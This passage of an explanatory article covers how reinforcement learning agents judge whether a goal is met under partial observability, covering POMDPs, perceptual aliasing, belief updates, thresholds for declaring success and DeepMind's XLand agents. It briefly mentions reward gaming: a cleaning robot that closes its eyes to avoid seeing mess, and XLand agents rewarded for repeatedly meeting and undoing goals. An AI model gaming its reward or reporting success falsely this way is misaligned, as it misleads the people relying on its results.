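# How reinforcement learning agents infer whether their goal is met from partial observations

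## Why can an agent fail to see whether its goal is met?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives input from the environment and picks an action. The action changes the environment, and a number called the reward scores the change. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* defines the agent's job as finding a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Training is usually divided into episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the task ends or time runs out.

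Many of the tasks researchers give reinforcement learning agents have a definite end, such as reaching a charger, shutting a door or bringing the right cup. Often the agent itself must determine whether it has reached that end, using only its sensors and memory. A robot with one forward-facing camera may have nothing in view that shows whether it has succeeded or failed.

### True states, observations and histories

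The true state is the full condition of the environment, whether or not anyone can see it. An observation is what the agent's sensors give it at one moment. Simple treatments of reinforcement learning assume that the agent perceives the exact state, as Kaelbling and colleagues do for most of their survey. Partial observability means that an observation does not determine the true state.

The standard model of acting under this condition is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as a tuple of six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

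- S is the set of true states.
- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has led to state s′.

S, A, T and R alone make up an ordinary Markov decision process, whose agent always knows the state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states. The agent should maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many authors list γ as a seventh part of the tuple. The letters vary, and some papers use O for the set of observations and Ω for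 the observation function.

R takes the true state as its argument. Nothing in the definition requires that the agent be able to observe whatever earns the reward.

A goal picks out the set of true states in which its condition holds, called G here, and goal status is whether the current state is in G. One observation settles goal status only if the states that could have produced it are all in G or all outside it. An agent can therefore fail to see whether its goal is met when a state in G and a state outside G can look the same. The agent doesn't need to know its exact state to know its goal status. In an example from the 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues, four cells lie in a row, and the three empty cells look identical while the goal cell produces its own observation. An agent there may be unsure which empty cell it is in, but it can always tell whether it has reached the goal.

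The agent's earlier observations and actions may still distinguish states that look the same now. The history is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions so far. It includes actions because an action can change a part of the state that the agent does not observe, as Baisero points out in *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*. When the history leaves several states possible, theorists describe the agent's uncertainty with a belief, a probability distribution over true states given the history.

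### A ball, a box and a small window

An egocentric observation, such as a single first-person camera image, is made from the agent's own position and facing direction. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version in MiniGrid, a widely used library of small grid worlds. The observation contains an image of the agent's view, the compass direction the agent faces, and the text of its instruction. In the task on Farama Foundation's *Put Next* page, the instruction has the form "put the blue ball next to the red box", and the image covers 7 by 7 cells. The image includes the agent's own row and the six rows ahead, with three cells to either side, so it shows nothing behind the agent.

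In a room with columns numbered 1 to 9 from west to east, the agent stands in column 5, faces east and drops the ball in column 6 of the same row. The goal is met if the box is in column 7, next to the ball, but not if it is in column 8, with an empty cell between them. While the agent faces east, the images in these two cases differ. After it turns left twice to face west, its window covers only column 5 and the columns west of it, so neither object is visible. The image, direction and instruction are then identical in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from this observation alone whether the goal is met.

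The agent can still tell the cases apart if it remembers the earlier image. MiniGrid worlds are deterministic by default and nothing else in this room moves, so the ball is where the agent last saw it. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about its own test environment, a maze of typically 3 by 3 to 8 by 8 cells that the player never sees. The player gets the grid size, the starting position and short text messages about blocked moves. Walls alone do not make the maze truly ambiguous, because a careful player can track its position from the start. The designers add other elements that can make one observation fit several locations, even for a player that keeps careful track of its moves. A second agent that pushed objects around the ball-and-box room would create the same kind of ambiguity.

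By default, MiniGrid doesn't require the agent to judge whether its goal is met. Farama Foundation lists two ways for the episode to end: the agent finishes the instructed task, or it reaches the step limit. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ step limit) for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that succeeds on step 40 of 100 gets 0.64. There is a "done" action, but Farama Foundation marks it as unused. The related task on Farama Foundation's *Put Near* page also ends as soon as the agent drops the right object near the target. An agent can therefore score highly in these tasks without ever representing whether the ball is next to the box, because the program ends the episode for it. If the automatic ending were removed and the agent had to end the task itself with "done", an agent with its back to the box would have to decide whether the task was finished.

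### Perceptual aliasing

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, used the term perceptual aliasing for different states that look alike to an agent, and showed that it can keep standard learning algorithms from settling on the best policy. In their experiments, the agent attended to only a few objects at a time in a world of blocks, and when it attended to the wrong ones, its internal state carried no useful information about the task. McCallum (1994), in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, defines aliasing as a mapping between world states and sensations that is not one-to-one, and lists occlusion, restricted range, a bounded field of view and limited attention as reasons why a robot's sensors miss what it needs. Some authors reserve the term for look-alike states that call for different actions, which still includes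 a state in which the agent should stop and a look-alike state in which it should carry on.

One of McCallum's mazes, now a standard illustration, is shaped like the letter M, with a five-cell corridor along the top and three two-cell legs hanging from its left end, middle and right end. The goal is the bottom cell of the middle leg. The agent has four sensors, which detect whether there is a wall immediately to the north, east, south and west. The maze's eleven cells produce only six different readings. In the upper cell of every leg, the agent senses walls only to the east and west, but it should go south in the middle leg and north in the side legs. A policy that always takes the same action for a given reading must therefore choose the wrong action in at least one of these cells.

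For goal status, the maze's three bottom cells matter more than the upper cells that discussions usually focus on. All three are dead ends with walls on three sides, so the agent cannot use its wall sensors alone to tell the goal from the two wrong dead ends. It can tell them apart by remembering the reading from two moves earlier, because the junction above the middle leg has a different wall pattern from the two corners.

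In experiments with mazes of this kind, the reward marks the goal. In *Resolving Perceptual Aliasing In The Presence Of Noisy Sensors*, Brafman and Shani rebuilt two of McCallum's mazes. They gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching one cell, and penalties of 1 for bumping into a wall and 0.1 for every move. As soon as the agent collected the 10, they moved it to another part of the maze. Learning algorithms that used only the current observation did poorly, but the same algorithms did well when given the last two observations.

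One early remedy was to avoid aliased states, which look the same to the agent as other states. McCallum describes an algorithm by Whitehead that assigns a very low value to any state with inconsistent rewards, so the policy stops going there. The algorithm works only if some path to the goal contains no aliased states. The M-shaped maze has no such path, because the only way to the goal is through the aliased states in the middle leg. Avoidance also cannot help an agent whose goal state is itself aliased.

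### Causes of ignorance about the goal

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, sort partial observability into eight categories, among them visual occlusion, noise and spatial uncertainty, and they add that the list is not exhaustive. Their categories concern the state as a whole. For goal status in particular, an agent's ignorance can have at least these causes:

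- The target is out of view. Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, gives the example of a robot that can see only forward and has to know whether there is a battery charger behind it.
- Something blocks the view. The target may be round a corner or inside a closed box, in which case facing the right way is not enough.
- The sensors are too coarse or too noisy. Miniworld, the three-dimensional companion to MiniGrid, gives the agent an image of 80 by 60 pixels by default, and from across a large room the gap between a ball and a box can shrink to less than one pixel. Noise does similar damage. When Brafman and Shani made each of the four wall sensors wrong 15% of the time, all four were right together only about 52% of the time. In one maze the average reward of a standard algorithm with a two-step memory fell from 1.51 to 0.45.
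- No image shows the property in question. In RockSample, a classic POMDP test problem, the agent has to collect good rocks and can find out which are good only by testing them with an unreliable sensor. Baisero uses a baby that cries with probability 0.8 when it is hungry and 0.1 when it is not. A carer who wants the baby fed can watch it closely and still not be sure. Motion belongs here as well, since one still image cannot show whether a cart has come to rest.
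- The effect comes later than the action. An agent that has to boil water can switch the kettle on correctly and then face several minutes in which the goal has not yet come true.
- The condition held once and no longer does. The agent shuts a door and leaves, and somebody opens it again. The agent can also undo its own work: one that must bring A next to B and C next to D may move A away again while it clears a path for C.
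- The agent does not know where it is. The office robot in the 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues may be almost certain that it stands in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If its errand was on the fourth, a perfectly clear view of the corridor does not settle the matter.

These cases need different remedies. The agent can check the charger by turning round, but it has to wait for the kettle. Memory is enough for a ball that nobody else can move. It misleads the agent about the door, because the agent remembers the door as shut.

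### The agent, the reward and the evaluator

The process that computes the reward and the evaluator who scores the result also need information about the episode. In MiniGrid, the agent observes only 49 cells at a time, but the program holds the whole grid in memory. The reward function can therefore check the true positions of the ball and box, and a researcher counting successes can use the same record.

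Outside simulation there is often no such record. Suppose a robot arm has to push a ball against a box but leaves it a few centimetres short, where the ball and box overlap in the robot's camera image. A program that computes reward from that image may count this as a success, while a person looking from the side sees the gap and scores a failure. In this case the agent and the reward process both lack information that the evaluator has. In other set-ups the reward process has information that the agent lacks, for instance from a sensor in the table that the robot cannot read. When reward depends only on what the agent's own camera shows, training can favour changing the image over changing the room, as with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing mess.

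A trained agent usually cannot observe its reward, although textbook diagrams show the reward going to the agent at every step. In the sample code that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues print, each step of the environment returns an observation and a reward as separate values, and only the observation goes into the policy. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes reward as a feedback signal for training. After training, developers typically fix the policy and stop computing reward, so the agent in use has no reward to detect. Designers can depart from this convention. In Whitehead and Ballard's 1991 model, the part of the agent that chooses actions receives past rewards along with its internal states.

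An agent may also be unsure what its instruction means, which is a different problem from not seeing enough of its surroundings. For example, it may not know whether a ball that touches a box only at a corner counts as "next to" it. An agent that sees the whole grid could still get this wrong. It would need to ask, or to learn how the person who gave the instruction uses the words. One can treat the intended meaning as another unseen part of the state in the POMDP, but the evidence about it still comes from people and not from the room. An agent that understands the instruction perfectly can still fail to see whether its goal is met because it is facing away from the box.

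## When should an uncertain agent declare that it is finished?

An agent that cannot see whether its goal is met must still decide whether to keep working, gather evidence or end the task. A stop action lets the agent end the task and declare it finished. MiniGrid's unused "done" action is an example. An agent makes a false success report if it declares success when the goal is not met, and a missed completion if it fails to declare success when the goal is met. When the agent should stop depends on the probability that the goal is met, given the agent's history, and on the penalties for mistakes and for gathering more evidence.

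### Belief and its update

A belief b gives every true state s a probability b(s). After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, it can compute its new belief b′ with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = [O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)] ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum combines the old belief with the transition probabilities to give the probability of each new state s′ before the agent takes the observation into account. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to the states that are more likely to produce o. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of receiving o, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent's belief that its goal is met, written b(G), is the sum of b(s) over all states s in G.

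For example, an agent presses a switch to light a lamp that is initially off. The press lights the lamp with probability 0.8, so the prediction step gives b(G) = 0.8. The agent's camera then reads "bright" with probability 0.9 if the lamp is on and 0.2 if it is off. If the camera reads "bright", a lit lamp gets the weight 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and an unlit one 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the new belief is 0.72 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.947. If it reads "dark", the weights are 0.08 and 0.16, and the belief falls to 1/3.

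The belief contains everything from the history that matters for choosing well, so an agent can forget individual observations once it has used them to update its belief. This lets us treat a POMDP as an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. The agent always knows its own belief, so this new process is fully observable. The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022) point out in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* that the set of all beliefs is uncountable, although an agent with a known starting belief can reach only countably many of them.

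### Arrival, certainty and declaration

The phrase "reach the goal" covers three objectives that come apart once the agent cannot see the true state.

Arrival means that the true state enters the goal set G at least once, whether or not the agent knows it. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) calls this the reachability objective. Certainty means that b(G), the probability the agent assigns to being in G, reaches 1. *Planning with Incomplete Information as Heuristic Search in Belief Space* (Bonet and Geffner, 2000) plans towards "target beliefs", which are the beliefs that make the goal certain. *Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) ends a run only when the probabilities of the goal states sum to 1. Declaration means that the agent takes a stop action, which it can do at any belief, and earns a reward that depends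 on the true state at that moment.

One press turns the lamp on 80% of the time. The agent can never be certain that the lamp is on, because the camera sometimes reads "bright" when the lamp is off. Three independent "bright" readings in a row raise the agent's belief to 0.997, but no number of readings raises it to 1. An agent told to stop only when certain would therefore never stop. It may still be sensible to declare the goal met after one "bright" reading, when the belief is 0.947.

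An agent can sometimes be certain that it has reached its goal without receiving any observations. Bonet and Geffner include this case, called conformant planning, in which the agent needs a sequence of actions that works from every possible starting state. For example, a robot that does not know which of nine columns it is in can move east eight times. If its motors never fail and walls simply stop it, it is then certain to be in the easternmost column.

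Bonet and Geffner also allow goals that consist purely of knowledge. An agent that has to find out whether a lamp is on has finished once the lamp is on in every state it considers possible, or off in every one. If the agent can operate the switch, it could settle the question by setting the lamp itself. To prevent this, the designer has to define the goal in terms of a copy of the lamp's original state that no action can change.

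An agent can also be certain that it has met its goal without knowing its exact state. Asadi and colleagues study an objective called belief-reachability, which requires the agent to know at some point that it is in a specific target state. Suppose the goal is for the ball to be next to the box. An agent that knows the ball is there, but not which of two cells the agent itself is in, has reached one of Bonet and Geffner's target beliefs without satisfying belief-reachability.

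An algorithm can require certainty about the goal in one part and only arrival in another. Blumenthal and Shani describe a planner that builds a tree of possible future actions and observations, and treats a branch as finished only if the agent would be certain it had reached the goal. To estimate how many steps remain beyond the edge of the tree, the planner takes one possible true state and simulates forward from it until the goal is met. The estimate therefore leaves out any further steps the agent would need to become sure. Blumenthal and Shani note that simulated actions chosen from a single state cannot reflect the value of missing information. One of their two remedies chooses actions for a set of possible states together and, after each simulated observation, removes the states that do not fit it.

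### Goal-POMDPs with a built-in signal

Much of the classical work on goals under partial observability assumes that the agent can tell when it has reached its goal. *Goal-HSVI*, a 2018 paper on planning algorithms by Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, defines a goal-POMDP using notation from a 2009 paper by Bonet and Geffner. Every action outside the goal state has a positive cost, and the agent tries to minimise its expected total cost until it gets there. Once in the goal state, it stays there and incurs no further cost. The agent receives a special observation, o_g, with probability 1 in the goal state and probability 0 everywhere else.

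From the first observation onwards, b(G) is therefore always 0 or 1. In the lamp example, this would be like having a bell that rings exactly when the lamp comes on. The agent may not know which corridor it is in or which door is locked, but it always knows whether it has arrived, so it doesn't need to declare anything. MiniGrid's automatic ending has much the same effect.

Planning remains hard even with this signal. Horák and colleagues construct a case in which the agent has to gamble on one of two actions to reach the goal. Gambling has an expected cost of about 50 whenever the agent does it, and waiting has a cost of 1 per step. HSVI, an established planning algorithm, initially underestimates the cost of waiting. At every step of its search, it estimates that waiting has a lower cost than gambling, so the search never ends. Their algorithm, Goal-HSVI, limits the length of each search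 and tracks the histories it has already explored, and they prove that it gets as close to the optimal cost as the user specifies.

### When a hidden goal makes no difference

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Bork and colleagues prove that assuming an arrival signal loses no generality for one common objective. That objective is the expected total undiscounted reward up to the first visit to a goal state, where the rewards are either all non-negative or all non-positive. The probability of arrival is a special case, with a reward of 1 for entering a goal state and 0 for everything else.

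Given a POMDP whose goal states the agent cannot recognise, they build a second one as follows:

1. Make a copy of every goal state, and give the copies a new observation that no other state produces.
2. Redirect every transition that led into a goal state to its copy, with the same probability and the same reward.
3. In each copy, leave the agent a single action, which keeps it there for ever and earns nothing.

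Any policy for the original POMDP can be used in the new one by following it until the new observation appears and then taking the only action available. Up to the first arrival, both versions visit the same states with the same probabilities and collect the same rewards. The original objective excludes later rewards, and the new POMDP gives none, so the policy has the same expected total reward in both. Every policy for the new POMDP corresponds to at least one policy for the original, so the best achievable expected total reward is also the same.

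The signal does not help the agent before it arrives. An agent with the signal can infer from silence that it has not arrived yet, but an agent without it can get the same benefit by always acting as though it had not arrived, because if it is wrong, its later actions no longer count. Suppose that a press can light the lamp but never turn it off. An agent with no camera can keep pressing, and the chance that the lamp is on rises from 0.8 to 0.96 to 0.992, just as it would with a signal.

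The proof depends on the rule that scoring ends at the first visit, and many real tasks have no such rule. An agent that must stop itself cannot keep acting as though it had not arrived. It eventually has to choose the stop action, and whether that is wise depends on b(G). An agent that keeps pressing after the lamp is lit also uses time and electricity, which the objective does not count.

The result also stops helping when the agent can undo the goal. Suppose that the switch is a toggle, and each press changes the lamp with probability 0.8. After two presses, the probability that the lamp has been on at some moment is 0.96, but the probability that it is on now is only 0.32. After three presses, the figures are 0.992 and 0.608. A blind agent that only needs the lamp to have been on at some moment should keep pressing for ever. If it has to declare that the lamp is on, it should stop after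 one press, when the probability is 0.8. The converted POMDP removes the danger of undoing the goal as well as the uncertainty about it, because the copies hold the agent in place from its first success.

### Reaching a goal without knowing it

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) remarks that "the policy can potentially achieve some goal without realizing it", because the paper's goals are conditions on true states, while the policy receives only observations. The paper proves that anyone who can query an agent that is nearly optimal at a wide enough range of these goals can recover the approximate transition probabilities of its environment from the agent's choices.

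The environment in the example is a line of five positions. A move succeeds only with some probability, and a successful move outwards from either end takes the agent back to the centre. At each step, the agent's sensor either gives the exact position or, with a fixed probability, reads "FAIL". The goal is to visit one end and then be in the centre at the next step. The agent's policy is to move left when the sensor gives a position and right when it reads "FAIL". Suppose the sensor shows that the agent is at the left end, and the agent moves left and lands in the centre, but the sensor then reads "FAIL". The agent has met the goal, but it cannot tell whether it is in the centre or still at the left end because the move failed.

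In the most extreme case, every state produces the same observation. Cifuentes shows that random movement, after a suitable first action, is then still optimal for the goals used in the proof. The environment is finite and the agent can get from any state to any other, so a random walk eventually visits every state, and the score does not penalise delay. A blind agent in a room of 49 cells will therefore reach the charger with probability 1 and score perfectly on arrival. But if it moves in a random direction at each step and stays in place when a wall blocks it, its chance of being on the charger at any given moment late in the walk is only about 1 in 49, so declaring that it had finished would almost always be a mistake.

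Cifuentes suggests defining goals in terms of observations instead. This would remove the oddity but weaken the theorem, because an agent could then be optimal without knowing much about the world behind its observations. A penalty for time might make the theorem false, since random movement is slow.

### Stopping as one of the agent's actions

Hansen (2007), in *Indefinite-Horizon POMDPs with Action-Based Termination*, instead lets the agent choose when to end the task. Müller and Biundo, in *HTN-Style Planning in Relational POMDPs Using First-Order FSCs*, summarise the model as having one or more terminal actions that end the process immediately from any state, negative rewards for all other actions, and no discounting. Amato and Zilberstein (2009) explain in *Achieving Goals in Decentralized POMDPs* that the reward for a terminal action may be positive or negative, depending on the true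 state. The agent always knows when it has ended the process, but it may not know whether it was right to do so.

Müller and Biundo give the example of an assistant that helps someone redecorate a flat. The assistant can ask for the person's preferred colour, call a painter, let the person do the painting or try to cheer them up. Its terminal action, "finish", incurs a large penalty if any room is not the colour the person wants. The assistant cannot observe this preference directly, but it can ask about it for a small penalty. It is allowed to finish without asking, but the penalty for finishing wrongly gives it a reason to ask first.

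The model also extends to several agents that cannot see everything the others see. Amato and Zilberstein require every agent to choose a terminal action at the same step. In one of their examples, two agents must meet on a grid, and each ends the task by staying put when it believes they are in the same square. They considered using fully observable goal states instead, but these complicate the problem because whether the team has reached the goal may depend on information that no single agent has.

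Under some conditions, requiring an agent to declare that it is finished does not reduce its best chance of success. Asadi and colleagues take a POMDP whose target state the agent can never leave and add one action that ends the run and reveals whether the agent was in the target. The best probability of ending the run in the target equals the best probability of reaching it, because the agent can act for long enough and then use the new action. This works because the agent stays in the target once it arrives, waiting carries no penalty, and a wrong ending is no worse than never arriving. The lamp problem below, by contrast, penalizes both looks and wrong declarations.

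### What a look is worth

Suppose the agent can press the lamp's switch only once and look at most once. A correct declaration gives a reward of 1, a wrong one gives −2, and quitting without declaring gives 0. Looking reduces the reward by 0.05. If the agent believes with probability p that it has met its goal, declaring has an expected reward of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. The agent's belief after the press is 0.8, so declaring immediately has an expected reward of 0.40, which is better than quitting.

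If the agent looks first, it should declare after "bright", when its belief is 0.947, and quit after "dark", when its belief is 1/3. The table compares the agent's options.

| Policy | Correct declaration | False success report | Missed completion | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare at once | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Look, then declare only if "bright" | 72% | 4% | 8% | 0.59 |
| Look at an occluded lamp, then declare | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.35 |
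| Quit at once | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0 |

Looking cuts false success reports from 20% to 4%, but it also makes the agent miss some completions. It adds 0.24 to the expected reward, before subtracting any penalty for the look itself. If the agent had to walk round a cupboard to see the lamp, the trip would be worthwhile as long as the penalties for walking and looking totalled less than 0.24. A perfect camera would add 0.40, because an agent that always knew the truth would earn 0.80 on average.

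A look is useful only if some possible reading would change what the agent does. When something blocks the view, the reading has the same probabilities whether the lamp is on or off, so the belief stays at 0.8 and the agent loses 0.05 by looking. If the blocked camera always reads "dark" and the agent, not knowing its view is blocked, takes this as evidence about the lamp, it will quit every time and end up with −0.05. A look is also useless when the agent's belief is already above 0.941, because even a "dark" reading would leave it above 2/3 and the agent would still declare that it is finished.

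The penalty for a wrong declaration can change the best choice. If the penalty is 5 instead of 2, the agent should not declare success when its belief is below 5/6. At a belief of 0.8 with the lamp out of view, it should then quit without declaring success, even though it has probably succeeded. With the lamp in view, looking first is worth 0.47.

Suppose the agent may look several times and the errors in its readings are independent. An agent that considers only one look at a time will give up too early. After a "dark" reading, its belief is 1/3. A second reading of "bright" would raise it to only 0.69, where a declaration is worth just 0.08, so a second look is not worth taking if it is the last. It is worth taking if a third look is available, because the agent can then check the surprising "bright" reading before acting on it. If the agent may look up to three times, the whole problem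 is worth about 0.63. However, repeated looks from the same spot may share their errors. If sunlight on the shade caused a wrong reading once, it may well do so again, and a picture from a new angle would then be more informative than another from the same spot.

Acting can also do more for the agent than looking. Suppose the agent can press again, with a penalty of 0.05, and a press never turns the lamp off. A second press raises its belief that the lamp is on to 0.96 without a look. Declaring then gives an expected reward of 0.83 after the penalty, compared with 0.59 for looking. With the toggle switch, a second press would be a bad mistake because it could turn the lamp off. For this reason, Kaelbling and colleagues describe optimal behaviour in a POMDP as similar to calculating the value of information, but more complex, because the agent has to weigh what an action reveals together with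 its reward and its effect on the world.

All these figures assume the agent has the right probabilities. Suppose the camera reads "bright" for 80% of unlit lamps, but the agent assumes 20%. By declaring success after "bright", the agent then reports success falsely in 16% of all episodes and earns only 0.35, less than if it had never looked. A trained agent usually starts without these probabilities, and has to learn when to look, or learn a model that estimates whether its goal is satisfied.

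### Thresholds and the stopping region

In general, let a correct declaration earn r, let a wrong one cost c, and let the best alternative be worth v. A declaration at belief p is worth pr − (1 − p)c, so the agent should declare when

p ≥ (c + v) ÷ (r + c)

With r = 1, c = 2 and v = 0, this gives the lamp's threshold of 2/3. If c and v are both 0, a wrong declaration is no worse than quitting, so the threshold is 0 and the agent may as well declare that it is finished, regardless of what it has seen. As the penalty for a wrong declaration grows, the threshold approaches 1.

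The alternative is often worth more than quitting, and v then depends on the belief. If the lamp agent can look once, it should quit below a belief of about 0.35, look between 0.35 and 0.91, and declare above 0.91. Its belief after the press is 0.8, so it should declare only if it cannot look. An agent given a better camera should therefore need more evidence before it declares, at least when the penalty for looking is small.

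With more than two states, a belief is a list of probabilities, and the beliefs at which the agent should declare form a convex region, meaning that if declaring is optimal at two beliefs, it is optimal at every mixture of them. This holds because a fixed plan's expected reward is an average over true states, weighted by their probabilities, and is therefore linear in the belief. The optimal value at each belief is the largest value that any plan achieves there, and the largest of several linear functions is convex. At a mixture of two beliefs, the optimal value is therefore at most the same mixture of the two optimal values. If declaring is optimal at both beliefs, it earns exactly that much at the mixture, since its own reward is linear, so no other plan can do better.

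*Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) gives this result for problems in which the agent chooses between stopping and continuing and the cost of stopping is linear in the belief. Each way of stopping has its own convex region of beliefs, but the regions need not touch. In the lamp problem, the agent should look when its belief falls between the region for quitting and the region for declaring.

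With two states, a convex region is an interval. If declaring is best when the agent is certain of success, the interval extends up to 1, so a single threshold describes it. Krishnamurthy also proves that there is a single threshold for two-state problems with some non-linear costs, provided, roughly, that the costs, transitions and observations respect the same ordering of the states. With more states, the boundary can be a curve that is hard to compute exactly, so Krishnamurthy approximates it with a flat boundary adjusted in simulation.

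The same theory covers goals that come true by themselves while the agent waits, such as water boiling. Krishnamurthy describes a decision-maker who must report when a changing system has reached a target state and can choose how long to wait between measurements. The decision-maker is penalized for reporting too early, for reporting too late, and for each measurement. Under these rules, an agent watching a kettle should decide when to check next based on how close the water probably is to boiling.

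### What no algorithm can compute

Bork and colleagues consider whether the best expected total reward up to the goal is at or below a given number. For POMDPs in general, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Informally, this is because the best policy may depend on an observation history of unlimited length. Whether a question about reaching the goal is decidable depends on the question, as Asadi and colleagues summarise as follows.

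| Question about arrival | POMDPs in general | Revealing POMDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Can some policy arrive with probability exactly 1? | Solvable in exponential time | Solvable in exponential time |
| Can policies get as close to probability 1 as one likes? | Undecidable | Solvable in exponential time |
| What is the best probability, to within a chosen error? | Undecidable | Solvable in exponential time |

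One of their examples shows how the first two questions can differ. The agent receives no information and has two actions, "wait" and "commit". Each wait moves the hidden state from "not ready" to "ready" with probability 1/2. Committing when the state is ready succeeds, but committing too early traps the agent permanently. If the agent waits n times before committing, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. No policy is best, because one more wait always raises the chance of success. In the original version, the agent has to succeed repeatedly, without end, so it needs unlimited memory to keep lengthening its waits. Adding a penalty for waiting gives the single-round problem a best policy. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and each wait subtracts 0.05, the agent should wait four times and then commit, with a 94% chance of success.

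Each time an agent enters a state in a revealing POMDP, it has some positive probability of learning exactly which state it is in. Asadi and colleagues prove that algorithms can then approximate the best probabilities of both arrival and belief-reachability, and that an optimal policy for belief-reachability always exists. But the guarantee is impractical. For a problem with four states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, their general bound allows for about 440 million steps before the agent comes within 1% of the best value, although most such problems would need far fewer.

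Even when an agent can become certain, it may earn more reward by declaring sooner. Suppose that each look at the lamp shows its true state with probability 0.1 and otherwise shows nothing. An agent that keeps looking until it is certain needs ten looks on average, which reduce its reward by 0.50. This leaves it with 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, less than the 0.40 it would get by declaring at once.

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every POMDP, but useful estimates are still possible for particular ones. Bork and colleagues compute guaranteed lower bounds for POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, and most of these bounds are less than 10% off. Horák and colleagues argue that goal-POMDPs need positive costs, because if some costs are negative, no algorithm can even approximate the best value in every case.

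The lamp example shows why a penalty for every step helps. No declaration earns more than 1, declaring at once is worth 0.40, and each look subtracts 0.05, so a policy that averages more than twelve looks is worse than declaring at once. Long series of looks must therefore be rare under any good policy, and a planner can ignore them with little loss. Amato and Zilberstein use a similar argument to limit the length of the plans their algorithm must consider for teams of agents.

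## Can an agent recognise success if it is never shown its reward?

A neural network that controls an agent usually receives neither its reward nor the probabilities used in the lamp example, so it has to learn to estimate from its observations whether its goal is met. Researchers look for such an estimate by probing, which means recording the network's activations (the numbers its units compute at each step) and trying to predict from them whether the goal is actually met.

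In an early study of this kind, DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a large family of simulated three-dimensional worlds containing cubes, spheres, ramps and other players (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*).

### Goals made of predicates

An XLand goal consists of predicates, which are statements about the true state such as "the purple sphere is near the black pyramid". Each predicate uses one of four relations (near, on, seeing or holding) or its negation. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and a goal can have several options joined by "or". For example, an agent may have to put the black pyramid near the yellow sphere or on the orange floor. The agent's reward is 1 at every step in which all the predicates of at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise.

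At each step the agent receives a first-person image, readings of the forces on anything it is holding, and its goal, but not its reward. It has no stop action, because every episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Even so, the agent should keep working until the goal is met and then usually leave the objects alone. An agent that cannot tell whether the goal is met will lose reward by undoing its success or by standing idle too soon.

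### What the agents learned from

A recurrent network takes in the agent's images and force readings and carries a summary of the past, its hidden state, from one step to the next. This network does not receive the goal. A small classifier, the predicate predictor, uses the hidden state to estimate whether each predicate in the goal is true.

The goal attention module combines these estimates with an encoding of the goal, and uses the result to select the relevant parts of the hidden state. It does this once for the whole goal and once for each option, estimating the future reward each time. If the estimate for an option is higher than the current estimate for the whole goal, the module switches to that option. This design is based on the fact that the best achievable reward for "A or B" is never lower than the best for A alone.

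Stooke and colleagues trained the predicate predictor on the predicates' true values, taken from the simulation state. These labels are privileged information, meaning that the agent had them during training but not afterwards. Training also included a separate estimate of future reward, which took the previous step's reward as an input. A further term in the training objective reduced the difference between this estimate and the agent's internal one.

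The XLand agents are not evidence that an agent can learn to recognise success from reward alone, because their training included the correct answers about the relations that make up each goal. The network had to learn to infer those answers from images and memory, and then to combine them according to the goal.

The first two of the five generations of agents also had an unusual reward, which was 1 whenever the goal went from unmet to met or from met to unmet. An agent could get it repeatedly by meeting the goal, undoing it and meeting it again. Stooke and colleagues used this to encourage exploration, because an agent that cannot see its reward risks losing reward whenever it moves something. It may also have given the agents a reason to keep track of whether the goal was met.

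AdA, a later DeepMind agent trained in an extended XLand, did receive its reward. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes an architecture that takes the previous reward as an input at every step. AdA had to discover hidden rules over repeated trials, and could use this feedback to do so. Since it earned reward only when its goal was satisfied, it could tell one step later whether it had met the goal, much as an agent in a goal-POMDP can from its special observation.

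### Searching the activations

To examine the 2021 agent, Stooke and colleagues collected 30,000 episodes on test tasks. They recorded the outputs of the recurrent network, the goal-encoding module, and the goal attention module, then fitted a separate Kohonen network to each set of outputs.

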